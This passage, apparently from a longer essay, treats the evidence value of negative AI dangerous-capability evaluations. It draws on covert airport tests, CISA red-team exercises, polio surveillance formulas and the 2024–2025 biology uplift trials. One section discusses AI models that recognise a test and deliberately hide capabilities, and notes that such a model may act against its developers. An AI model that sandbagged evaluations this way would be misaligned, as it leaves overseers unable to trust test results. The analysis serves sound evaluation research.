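Two of the veterans' facilities had metal detectors. The official record of the airport tests is vaguer than the leak. In *Frustrated Travelers*, the department's inspector general, Roth (2016), told the Senate only that the results were "troubling and disappointing". A source told ABC News that performance improved in the next round, in 2017, though lawmakers still called it poor.

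Some of these samples are small. Fourteen detections in 27 tests are compatible with a true rate from 32% to 71%, and GAO did not choose the buildings as a representative sample. But the agency that oversees the guards found a similar rate in hundreds of its own tests.

Over the same four years as those internal tests, the guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items. Nobody can calculate the guards' sensitivity from that count without knowing how many items they missed. Similarly, an AI evaluator's list of past discoveries isn't enough to calculate sensitivity without knowing how many dangers the evaluator missed.

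A detection rate is also of limited use for improving a test, because it doesn't show why the test missed something. The guard service recorded "human factor" as the reason in more than 80% of cases, even where the written account pointed to faulty equipment or a badly done second search. An AI evaluator who misses a planted capability should find out why, because a larger computing budget won't help if the grader failed to recognise a good answer.

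Covert tests stop working when staff know about them. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, had headquarters teams and local staff each run the same scenarios, expecting similar results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that local staff recorded higher detection rates at passenger checkpoints than headquarters teams did in all three half-year periods it examined. Each time, the gap was larger than the TSA's rules allowed. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew a test was in progress because the testers always used the same bag. The TSA had been reporting the local figures to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

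Leaks can spoil a test even when an outsider runs it. Defense Daily reported that TSA officials compromised the inspector general's covert tests in 2006 by circulating the testers' methods and a description of one tester.

The TSA's inspection office took precautions that AI evaluators could copy. Because word of a test spreads, its teams told the airport's security director just before the test began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round. They also excluded results from any officer who had already faced the same test item.

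### Simulated attacks and empty-handed hunts

In 2022 a large organisation that runs critical infrastructure asked the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to attack its network. In this kind of exercise, the planted threat is a team of intruders, and the test measures whether the organisation's monitoring staff notice them and respond. CISA's team first tried to get in and stay hidden, then tried to provoke a response. CISA (2023) reported that the organisation, whose security it had considered mature, detected nothing in three months, even when the team was trying to be noticed.

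An extra login check kept the attackers out of one sensitive system, so some of the organisation's defences worked. However, its monitoring staff could no longer offer a lack of alerts as evidence that nobody had broken in. One campaign can't give a precise detection rate, but it is enough to show that the organisation could not assume its monitoring would detect an intrusion.

In a threat hunt, analysts plant nothing and search a network for an intruder who may already be inside. They can measure coverage, meaning how many of the known methods of intrusion they were able to look for. CISA and the Coast Guard (CISA and USCG, 2025) described a hunt at another critical infrastructure organisation that found no sign of an intruder. The hunters could not complete their plan, partly because the organisation's logs were inadequate. Workstation logs never reached the central monitoring system, and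 the organisation had not kept its logs long enough for a thorough search of past activity.

Because of the gaps in the records, the hunters could not properly search for intruders who use legitimate accounts and the network's own tools, as sophisticated attackers do. With the organisation's permission, they also showed that someone could use a carelessly stored password to move from one workstation to another. They would have needed the missing workstation records to see whether anyone had already misused such accounts.

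Suppose a hunt covers 60% of intrusion methods and detects 90% of the intruders who use them. If intruders choose their methods at random, the hunt detects 54% of them overall. If skilled intruders prefer the other 40% of methods, it detects a much smaller share of the people it most needs to find. CISA and USCG did not report a detection rate, but they named what they could not search for, which stopped readers from taking the result as a general all-clear. An AI evaluator who had no time to test a model with certain tools could likewise name those tools.

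### Reference models as positive controls

To apply the method to AI, an evaluator needs a reference model that has the capability being tested. It could be an older model that showed the capability in a more thorough test, or one that a developer has trained to have it. If the capability is too dangerous to create on purpose, the evaluator may have to use a harmless task of similar difficulty instead.

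The evaluator then runs the full procedure on the reference model, with the same tools, computing budget, staff, deadline and graders as for the new model. The testers should not know which model they have, because if they know that the capability is there, they will probably keep looking until they find it. Each run should use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the last one, which is Kaur's condition for counting runs as independent.

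The choice of reference model matters as much as the choice of test bag. A model far above the threshold is like an unrealistic X-ray image, because almost any test would catch it. A model just above the threshold gives a more useful figure. Kaur points out that however many runs the evaluator does, it is still an assumption that the reference model is a suitable stand-in for the new one.

The evaluator also needs a model known to lack the capability, to measure how often the procedure raises a false alarm. The usual X-ray system can't measure this rate because it plants only threats. Systems that insert images of whole bags can include harmless ones and count how often screeners object to them. For AI, Kaur considers this rate harder to estimate than the detection rate, since somebody must already know that the reference model is acceptable. A tiny, outdated model could safely be assumed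 to lack the capability, but it would be a poor reference because hardly any test would raise an alarm over it. If the evaluator can establish only an upper limit for the false-alarm rate, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of what a clean result is worth.

The table shows why both rates are necessary. Each row is a different attack procedure, and the last two columns show how far the odds of danger fall when the attack fails. The first three pairs of rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real procedures. The fourth is added for comparison.

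| Succeeds against dangerous models | Succeeds against acceptable models | Odds divided by, after one failed campaign | After five failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1% | 2 | 30 |

The first three procedures have the same success rate against dangerous models, the figure red teams tend to publish. But a single failure of the first is better evidence of safety than five failures of the second, and failures of the third are no evidence of safety. An attack could end up in the second or third row if its grader counted any fluent technical answer as dangerous. The attack would then be scored as a success against nearly every model, and its occasional failures would have little to do with whether the model was dangerous. The fourth procedure misses half the dangerous models, but it is still more informative than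 the second because it almost never succeeds against an acceptable one.

The 59,049 shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes five fully independent campaigns and exact knowledge of both rates. A dozen or so control runs can't provide that knowledge.

A measured detection rate applies only to the procedure the evaluator ran, so an evaluator who changes the prompts, the tools or the budget should rerun the controls. The same concern applies to airport screening. In 2025 US airports began letting passengers keep their shoes on, and CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that investigators later questioned whether the scanners could detect threats in footwear.

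### Too little effort, too little compute

A procedure that works on the reference model can still miss some of what a newer model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured one cause, the limit evaluators place on computing. An AI agent works through a task by producing tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and most evaluations stop it after a fixed number of tokens.

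AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in one set of cybersecurity tests only when given budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed 50 million. The researchers also estimated each model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly two hours to 14.

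Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into one simulated network, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a smaller budget would have recorded a negative result for every model.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Among models released over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with the larger budget. This is a problem for positive controls, because the reference model will often be older. A test that finds the capability in last year's model with 2.5 million tokens may need far more tokens to find it in this year's model.

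More compute doesn't always help. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where agents can check their own work, for example by running code. Its researchers have tested the link between human working time and tokens only in cybersecurity and software, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to biology.

To check whether a test's token budget was large enough, evaluators can run it at several budgets and see whether the score is still rising. If it is, the score at the largest budget is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more tokens no longer let the model complete harder tasks. Finding that budget costs money, and AISI is also looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

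Besides giving the model more tokens, evaluators rewrite prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, remove its refusals and give it better tools. If they improve their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the test, they will overestimate the model's abilities, so AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends keeping the two sets of tasks separate. AISI acknowledged at the time that it was far from drawing out everything a determined user could. It also thought the science was too young for an outside evaluator to certify a system as safe.

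### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may hide a capability that it would use elsewhere. The positive control then overstates the test's chance of detecting that capability, because the evaluator measures the detection rate on a reference model that isn't hiding anything and applies it to a model that may be.

Suppose a procedure has a measured detection rate of 90% on reference models and a false-alarm rate of 10%, but half of all dangerous models would recognise every campaign and hide the capability. One clean campaign then divides the odds of danger by 1.6, whereas it would divide them by 9 if no models hid the capability. A second clean campaign adds nothing, because the first has ruled out most of the dangerous models that don't hide the capability, and those that do would pass any number of campaigns. Kaur makes the same point more generally: when a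 single decision by the model determines all the results, repeating the test cannot add much information.

Evaluators could borrow the TSA's method and run two versions of the same test, one easier to recognise than the other. A large difference in scores would be a reason to distrust the clean result. Equal scores would be somewhat reassuring, but the model might have recognised both versions.

### The objection that tests give only lower bounds

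Some researchers think that no amount of testing can show that a capability is absent. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can only establish the minimum a model can do, because a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right approach. They also argue that there is no principled way to know when evaluators have got the best out of a model. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a public benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

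The objection is correct about what a model might ever be made to do, but a release committee can often manage with a narrower claim. Suppose an evaluator measures the procedure's false-alarm rate and its detection rate on reference models just above some level of capability, then finds nothing in the new model. The evaluator can conclude that the new model is unlikely to have that level of capability when people work on it with similar skill and resources. If that level is well below the developer's threshold, the difference is a safety margin against attackers who do somewhat better than the evaluators.

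Barnett and Thiergart accepted part of this for misuse, where the only capabilities that count are those that people can draw out. Testing can work there in principle if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing them out. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. But the two researchers doubted that evaluators were doing well enough in practice. They also wrote that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That is true when the procedure's accuracy has not been measured, but it is too pessimistic for a procedure with known rates of 90% and 10%, unless the new model differs from the reference models in some way that matters.

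Deciding how large the margin should be is harder. Suppose a developer's threshold is a time horizon of eight hours, and a test with a budget of 2.5 million tokens gives an estimate of two hours. This fourfold margin would be too small if a larger budget raised the estimate sevenfold, as AISI's did. The evaluator should therefore raise the budget until the score levels off, and only then add a margin for better tools and methods. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% suggests that this second margin would also have to be large.

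No margin is reliable once attackers have the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If a developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, attackers can retrain the model as freely as the evaluators could and take as long as they like. A well-funded state may be better at this than any evaluator.

Some developers also use a margin to cover future models. They test for an easier capability that they expect to appear first, and treat its absence as a sign that the dangerous one is still some way off. Barnett and Thiergart reply that nobody can guarantee that order. A new training method, or a better way of drawing out a model's abilities, could produce both capabilities at once.

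Evaluators cannot make the narrower claim about a capability that no model has yet shown, because they have no reference model to test the procedure on. They also can't train the new model to reveal the capability, because nobody has examples to train it on. For example, a model might discover a kind of security flaw that no human has thought of, and evaluators would have no test for it and no way of knowing that they needed one.

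The claim is weakest when the worry is that a model will act on its own against its developers' wishes. The danger then depends on what the model can do by itself, which may be more than anyone has managed to elicit from it. Such a model would also have a reason to do badly on the test, so a detection rate measured on cooperative reference models would not apply to it.

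## How repeated negative results add up and go out of date

If a developer tests five successive models for the same danger and finds nothing each time, the five results together ought to count for more than one. But the oldest results came from models that few people still use, and attackers may have better tools now than the evaluators had then.

Veterinary epidemiologists have a method for combining negative test results and giving less weight to older ones. Countries that export livestock have to show that their herds are free of certain infections, but they can't test every animal, and a new shipment can bring an infection back. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, describe the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Researchers have since applied the method to human diseases,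 including polio.

### What "free" means

Proving with certainty that a country is free of an infection would require a perfect test on every individual. Epidemiologists instead choose a level of infection, called the design prevalence, and ask whether their surveillance would have detected an infection at least that common. "Free" then means "below the design prevalence", much as "no uplift" in a well-planned trial means "less uplift than the margin".

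System sensitivity, written S below, is the probability that the whole surveillance system detects at least one case in a given period if the infection is present at the design prevalence. It depends on every step, from a farmer noticing a sick cow to a laboratory finding the virus, so it can be very low even when the laboratory test is good.

### A scenario tree for polio in Australia

Polio is hard to find because most infected people have no symptoms and fewer than one in 50 become paralysed. Surveillance relies on doctors reporting every child under 15 with acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden floppy weakness of the limbs, and sending stool samples to a laboratory. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, calculated how well this worked in Australia between 2000 and 2005.

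They used a scenario tree, the standard method for such calculations. The tree first divides the population into groups that differ in their risk of infection or their chance of detection, in this case by state, age and immunity. In each group, some people are infected, at a rate set by the design prevalence. The tree then follows an infected person through the steps that lead to detection: the person becomes paralysed, a doctor reports the case, somebody collects two stool samples in time, and the laboratory finds the virus. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding up the branches gives u, the average chance that the system detects an infected person. If d is the design prevalence and n the number of people under surveillance, then

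S = 1 − (1 − d × u)^n

A rough calculation with national averages shows where sensitivity is lost. At one infection per 100,000 people, about 40 Australian children would have the virus. About 13 would be under five, each with a 0.5% chance of paralysis, and 27 would be older, each with a 1% chance. The expected number of paralysed children is therefore about one third. Doctors obtained adequate stool samples in only 29% of reported cases, and the laboratory test finds the virus in about 97% of infected samples. The expected number of detections is about 0.09 a month, so the chance of at least one is about 9%. The full tree, which allows for under-reporting in some states, gives a median of 8.2%. At one infection per million, it gives 0.9%.

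Nobody can change how rarely polio paralyses people, but Australia could have collected more samples. Watkins and colleagues estimated that meeting the World Health Organization's targets for reporting and sampling would have raised the monthly sensitivity from 8.2% to 23.8%. They suggest that specialists may have skipped the samples because another condition could be diagnosed quickly.

### Update, then discount

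Let P be the probability that the country is free of the infection before a surveillance period begins. If the country is free, the period will be clean, because the method assumes that follow-up tests expose every false alarm. If the country is infected, the period will still be clean with probability 1 − S. After a clean period, the probability of freedom is therefore

P(free) = P / [P + (1 − P)(1 − S)]

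Watkins and colleagues started from 50%. With a sensitivity of 8.2%, one clean month raises that to only 52.1%.

The infection may arrive from abroad before the next month begins. If i is the chance of a new introduction in each period, the evaluator multiplies the probability of freedom from infection by 1 − i and uses the result as the new P. Australia had no known outbreak in the 360 months up to the end of 2007, and from that record Watkins and colleagues derived an average i of about 0.28% a month.

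After five years of negative results, confidence reached 96.9% at a design prevalence of one per 100,000. Without the small discount for the chance that the virus had returned, it would have reached 99.4%. The table gives the medians from the simulations.

| Clean years | 1 per 100,000, actual surveillance | 1 per 100,000, WHO targets met | 1 per million, actual surveillance | 1 per million, WHO targets met |
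|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2% | 95.4% | 51.4% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 99.1% | 52.8% | 62.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 99.4% | 56.5% | 77.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 99.4% | 61.9% | 88.7% |
| 20 | 97.8% | 99.4% | 69.3% | 92.7% |

The same five clean years support 96.9% confidence that fewer than about 200 Australians were infected, but only 56.5% confidence that fewer than about 20 were. Quoting the first figure without the design prevalence omits the most important information. One year of surveillance that met the WHO targets would have provided as much evidence as nearly four years of Australia's actual surveillance.

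### The ceiling on confidence

The first column of the table stops rising after about ten years because, by then, each clean month adds only as much confidence as the chance of a new introduction takes away.

Call the confidence at that point, just before a test, Q. The bottom line of the update formula can be rewritten as 1 − S(1 − Q), so a clean test divides Q by that amount. The discount then multiplies the result by 1 − i. Confidence comes back to Q only if the two amounts are equal:

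1 − S(1 − Q) = 1 − i, so Q = 1 − i/S

That is the highest confidence the country can sustain just before each new test. Just after a clean test, before the discount, it is a little higher:

ceiling = (1 − i/S) / (1 − i)

*Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives both versions. With Australia's average figures (S = 8.4%, i = 0.28%), the ceiling is 96.9%. This matches the five-year figure only by coincidence, since the formula uses averages and the table shows medians. At one infection per million, the ceiling is about 69%, and even a century of negative monthly results would not raise the figure above that.

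The ceiling exists only when i is smaller than S. If new introductions are more likely than detections, confidence falls towards zero even if every test comes back clean. AusVet, the animal-health consultancy where Sergeant worked, points out in the guide to its online calculator that the formula can also give a floor. Someone who begins with more confidence than the system can sustain will lose some of it, even when all the results are clean.

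### Counting the paralysis that is not polio

A country that reports no polio cases may have no polio, or may not be looking for it. The global eradication programme tells the two apart by counting cases of sudden paralysis in children that have other causes. These cases still occur after polio has gone, so doctors and health officers will keep finding them if they are alert.

The programme therefore expects each country to find and investigate a minimum number of paralysis cases that turn out not to be polio. The target is one case a year per 100,000 children under 15, or two in regions where wild polio still circulates. Countries must also collect adequate stool samples in at least 80% of cases. WHO certifies a region as free of polio only after at least three years of surveillance at this standard without finding wild virus.

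The indicator rewards searching. A health officer who investigates a paralysed child and rules out polio raises the country's score, so nobody needs to find polio, or exaggerate a doubtful case, to show that they are working. The indicator is also a kind of positive control that nobody has to plant, since children paralysed by other causes pass through the same clinics and paperwork as a child with polio would. It can't show whether the laboratory would recognise the virus, so the programme tests its laboratories' proficiency separately, as *Surveillance To Track Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Stehling-Ariza, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) explains.

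A country can have a good national rate and still have large local gaps. In 2022 Mozambique found 5.7 non-polio cases per 100,000 children, well above the target, but fewer than one in six of its people lived in an area that met both targets. Mozambique had eight wild polio cases that year, caused by a virus related to strains from Pakistan.

### How Nigeria passed the test and still had polio

By the summer of 2015, Nigeria had gone a year without a case of wild polio, and its surveillance was strong. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Etsano, Gunnala and colleagues, 2015), published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reported 14.8 cases of paralysis not caused by polio per 100,000 children in 2014, more than seven times the target. Health workers had collected adequate stool samples in 97% of cases. In 2015 to date, the annualized rate was 13, with adequate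 samples in 99% of cases.

The jihadist group Boko Haram controlled parts of Borno and Yobe states in the north-east, so officials had added reporting sites and community informants there and checked the figures weekly. The 2015 rate reached 17.0 in Borno and 27.7 in Yobe.

The one bad sign was that two of the six wild polioviruses that laboratories sequenced in 2014 differed greatly from their nearest known relatives. Polioviruses mutate as they spread, so a large genetic difference means that the virus has been passing from person to person undetected. Etsano and colleagues reported this evidence of gaps in surveillance alongside the excellent indicators, and still described Nigeria as poised to leave the list of polio-endemic countries.

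A statistical model also gave an encouraging result. Famulare (2015), in *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, estimated an 84% probability that the virus had been eliminated as of March 2015. If it had survived, the model gave at least a 95% chance of a new case by the end of the year. Famulare also tried a pessimistic version in which surveillance missed half of all cases, but evenly across the country. The model ignored where infected people lived, on the grounds that good surveillance samples every population.

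WHO took Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries in 2015, a year with no new cases. On 10 August 2016, Nigeria reported wild polio in two children in Borno, and two more cases followed in September. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017), the CDC's account, reports that the viruses were only distantly related to one another and that their closest known relative dated from 2013. Later CDC analyses moved that date back to 2011, which meant the virus had spread undetected for about five years.

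For two years, polio workers had been unable to work effectively in about half of Borno's settlements, and in insurgent-held areas they had done no surveillance or vaccination. Nearly two-thirds of the state's health facilities were in ruins. *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas* (Forbi, Musa and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate from satellite images that about 468,800 children under five were trapped in inaccessible parts of Borno in December 2016. Many people in the programme had believed these populations were too small and scattered to keep the virus circulating.

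The indicator didn't show this because it is an average. Officials would record a statewide rate of 17 per 100,000 if they found 34 per 100,000 in one half of the state and none in the other. Searching harder in the accessible half would have raised the rate without making officials any more likely to find the virus in the other half. Nnadi and colleagues also found inconsistent reporting in some fully accessible areas, so the conflict doesn't explain everything.

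In the update formula, an area that nobody can reach has S = 0, so a clean month there leaves P unchanged. This puts another ceiling on confidence, even if the virus can never be reintroduced. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance that any surviving virus was confined to unreachable areas. An endless run of clean months could then raise confidence in elimination from 50% to only 83%.

#### Running the method backwards

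In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) retrospectively applied a scenario tree to polio surveillance in Nigeria. Their tree covers each of the country's 774 local government areas and includes sewage sampling as well as paralysis cases. They estimated a monthly sensitivity of only 5% to 9% between 2014 and 2016, despite the outstanding indicators. Under their model, confidence that Nigeria was free of wild polio was 85% by July 2016, after 23 months without a detection, and 98% for August 2020, when WHO certified Africa free of it.

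Nightingale and colleagues consider both figures consistent with what happened. That is fair, but it is weak support, because an 85% forecast should be wrong about one time in seven and a single country can't show whether this one was well judged. They also chose their assumptions after the outcome was known. A design prevalence of one per 10,000 instead of one per 100,000 would have produced high confidence by mid-2015.

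The tree's confidence estimate may even have been too high, since it partly relied on the reporting rates that had misled everyone else. Nightingale and colleagues note that these rates stayed far above target in most areas despite the conflict. They also treated paralysis reports and sewage samples as independent, although fighting can stop both at once, so negative results from the two together are weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

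#### Mapping where the search had reached

The programme remedied this by measuring where it had searched. *Conducting public health surveillance in areas of armed conflict* (Wiesen, Dankoli and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with staff who had recruited informants inside the inaccessible areas. Some informants negotiated with insurgents to bring paralysed children out for testing. Staff used satellite positioning to map the settlements they had reached, and the programme began tracking the number of places reached as well as the number of cases. By the end of 2017, the estimated number of trapped children in Borno had fallen to 157,000.

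An indicator that people work towards can also mislead because its data are bad. VanderEnde, Voorman and colleagues (2020), in *New analytic approaches for analyzing and presenting polio surveillance data*, note that officers may report cases that are not true paralysis, or leave out cases they found too late. Field reviews in Nigeria had found some cases that nobody could verify. The researchers looked for figures that were too good to be true, such as a country where almost no stool samples were late. Of 16 countries whose reported performance met the targets for most of their population, ten had at least one suspicious pattern and four had three. These patterns don't prove that anyone falsified data, but auditors can use them to decide where to look.

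### A clean record across model releases

In the AI version of the formulas, the dangerous capability corresponds to the infection and each release to a surveillance period. The design prevalence is the capability level the test is meant to detect. A new introduction is any change since the last test that could have put the capability within a user's reach, such as a new model, a new tool connected to an old model, or a new elicitation method like a larger token budget.

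Suppose that the evaluators' test has a 60% chance of detecting the capability if it is there (S = 0.6), and that each release has a 10% chance of introducing it (i = 0.1). Both numbers are invented. A release committee that starts at 50% will be 71% confident after the first clean test. The next release cuts that to 64% before anyone has tested it, and a clean test raises it to 82%. After the third, fourth and fifth clean tests, confidence reaches 87%, 90% and 92%. It can never pass the ceiling:

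(1 − 0.1/0.6) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.926, or about 93%

Each new release then lowers the committee's confidence back to 83% until the evaluators test again. If a committee began 99% sure, its confidence would gradually fall to the same two figures.

The next table shows how the ceiling depends on the two inputs. The first number in each cell is the highest confidence a long clean record can sustain just after a test, and the second is the confidence left at the next release.

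| | i = 2% | i = 10% | i = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 30% | 95%, then 93% | 74%, then 67% | 42%, then 33% |
| S = 60% | 99%, then 97% | 93%, then 83% | 83%, then 67% |
| S = 90% | 99.8%, then 98% | 99%, then 89% | 97%, then 78% |

The middle cell on the left is close to a worked example for an animal disease in a statistical software manual on RDocumentation. In that example, S = 0.6 and i = 0.02 give a ceiling of 98.6%.

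A more sensitive test greatly raises confidence in the model just tested, but raises confidence in the next one much less. Sergeant gives the sensitivity needed to keep confidence above a target at all times as i/(1 − target). With i at 10%, keeping confidence above 85% requires a sensitivity of 67%. A target of 95% would require 200%, which is impossible, because even a perfect test leaves only 90% confidence in an untested release. A committee that wants more than 90% has to test each model before release or make smaller changes between releases.

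### When a negative finding expires

The discount also determines when a negative finding expires. If confidence was P after the last clean test and k changes have happened since, confidence is now P(1 − i)^k. In the example, a committee that was 93% confident would be 83% confident after one change and 75% after two. If it requires at least 80% confidence, the finding expires at the second change.

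When the developer controls the changes to a model, it makes sense to date a negative result by counting those changes instead of months, because an unaltered model does not become more capable just because time passes. But outsiders also build tools and discover ways around a model's safeguards, often without telling the developer, so a negative result needs a calendar expiry date as well.

Animal-health rules use both yearly reconfirmation and suspension. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, 2024) has countries reconfirm their disease-free status every November and picks 10% of the reconfirmations for a comprehensive review. Under its Terrestrial Code, a country stays on the list of those free from foot-and-mouth disease only if it shows each year that it still meets the conditions. WOAH can also suspend a status. Under a draft revision of the rules (WOAH, 2025), a country that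 doesn't recover its status in time would lose it and have to apply again. A developer could likewise retest its models every year and, in between, suspend a negative finding as soon as someone publishes a much better elicitation method.

An out-of-date finding is still true, but it should no longer be used in decisions about anything other than what it tested. For example, the 2025 laboratory trial in which AI gave novices little overall help remains good evidence about the models it tested, but stronger models have since replaced them.

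### Capability does not arrive like a virus

The assumption that i is constant is the weakest part of applying this model to AI. An imported virus arrives more or less by chance, so a month without one is little evidence about the next month. But AI capability rises from one model to the next, so a series of negative results may only mean that models have not yet reached the threshold.

Suppose that before the first test a committee is 90% confident that the capability is absent, and that the test has a sensitivity of 60%. The chance that the capability appears is 5% at the second release, then 10%, 20% and 40% at the next three as models approach the threshold. If all five tests come back clean, the committee's confidence after successive tests should be 96%, 96%, 94%, 88% and 74%. Confidence should be lowest after the fifth test, but a committee that only counted clean results would be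 most confident then.

Even for livestock, the probability of introduction, i, is the hardest number to estimate. Meletis and colleagues consider it almost impossible to estimate from data, because introductions are rare and their circumstances differ, and they suggest treating it as a reasoned belief. AI evaluators have fewer past cases than veterinarians. They could publish their confidence for several values of i, so that a reader who expects rapid progress can use a higher value.

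The formulas also assume that each test has an independent chance of finding what earlier tests missed. If evaluators missed a capability because they never gave the model a certain tool, the same test will miss it again at the next release, and negative results will accumulate as they did in Borno. Changing the test between releases would help, as long as evaluators rerun the positive controls.

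A test that records scores can show successive models getting closer to the threshold while every result is still negative. Epidemiologists have no comparable way to see a virus approaching before it enters the country. If the last three models completed 5%, 15% and 40% of the steps in a dangerous task, the chance that the next one will complete them all is clearly higher than it was three releases ago. The evaluator should raise i accordingly, but can do so only if the earlier reports gave the scores as well as the negative results.

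If evaluators find that a stronger model lacks a capability, its weaker predecessors probably lack it too, at least with the same tools and elicitation. This inference can fail, because a model that is stronger overall can be worse at a particular task. A negative result for an older model is much weaker evidence that a newer one lacks the capability.

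## A full example from the laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Its main result rests on the nine participants who succeeded, four with AI models and five without. In November 2026, when the models in the trial were already out of date, researchers were still arguing about what this result meant. The argument had begun two years earlier, over two smaller studies.

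### Two null results from 2024

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recruited 15 teams of three people and asked each team to plan a biological attack. Every team had internet access, and some also had a chatbot. Outside experts scored the plans, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between the teams with a chatbot and those without. It announced that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this might be an overstatement, because the teams had only written plans.

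RAND's test also had trouble with elicitation. Partway through, its researchers noticed that some teams could not get past the chatbots' safety features, so they added a team that had long experience with language models. That team scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding ordinary teams. The researchers took this as a sign that the people on a team mattered more than access to a chatbot. It could equally mean that the ordinary teams' scores reflected what the chatbots refused to say more than what the chatbots knew.

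OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used only the internet and the other half also had GPT-4. Graders marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI reported that neither rise was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

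Marcus, a retired New York University professor, rightly objected that OpenAI had hidden a real effect by using the Bonferroni correction. The correction suits studies that test many unrelated ideas, but OpenAI's study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. Walsh reports that the result would have been significant without the correction.

Some of Marcus's other arguments were weaker. On one task, four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a worrying score, against one of 25 without it, and Marcus presented this as a possible fourfold increase. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 17% of the time. Marcus also pointed out that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times if the results were independent. They were not independent, because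 the same 50 people did every task.

By the definitions used here, both studies were inconclusive. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects, and that it did not know how large an effect would matter. Nobody could say that the uplift was too small to matter, because no margin had been chosen in advance. Neither study tested whether anyone could carry out the work.

### The design of the 2025 trial

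*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were switched off, which avoided RAND's problem with refusals.

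The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, but no instructions for the experiments. They attempted five tasks with low-risk materials. A core sequence of three tasks stood in for the work of making a virus: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three.

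Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began. The participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their samples did not. After the laboratory work ended, the researchers had to lower the standard for success in virus production and replace their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they learned who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favour either group. They also counted people who dropped out as failures, which prevented a group from looking better because its weakest members had left.

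### What happened

| Outcome | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest sign of uplift came from cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. This comparison is less reliable because attendance was not randomly assigned.

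For the full groups, the estimated difference in cell culture is a rise of nearly 14 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 29.

Some of the smaller gaps are hard to interpret. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, which more of the AI group did. Even if those who qualified had then succeeded at the same rate in both groups, the AI group would still have led by nearly half the gap in the table.

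Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This suggests that the models helped people get started and go further, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because anyone who completed a late step had already completed the earlier ones. A lead gained at the first step of a task could therefore show up again at all the others.

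### Three ways to read nine successes

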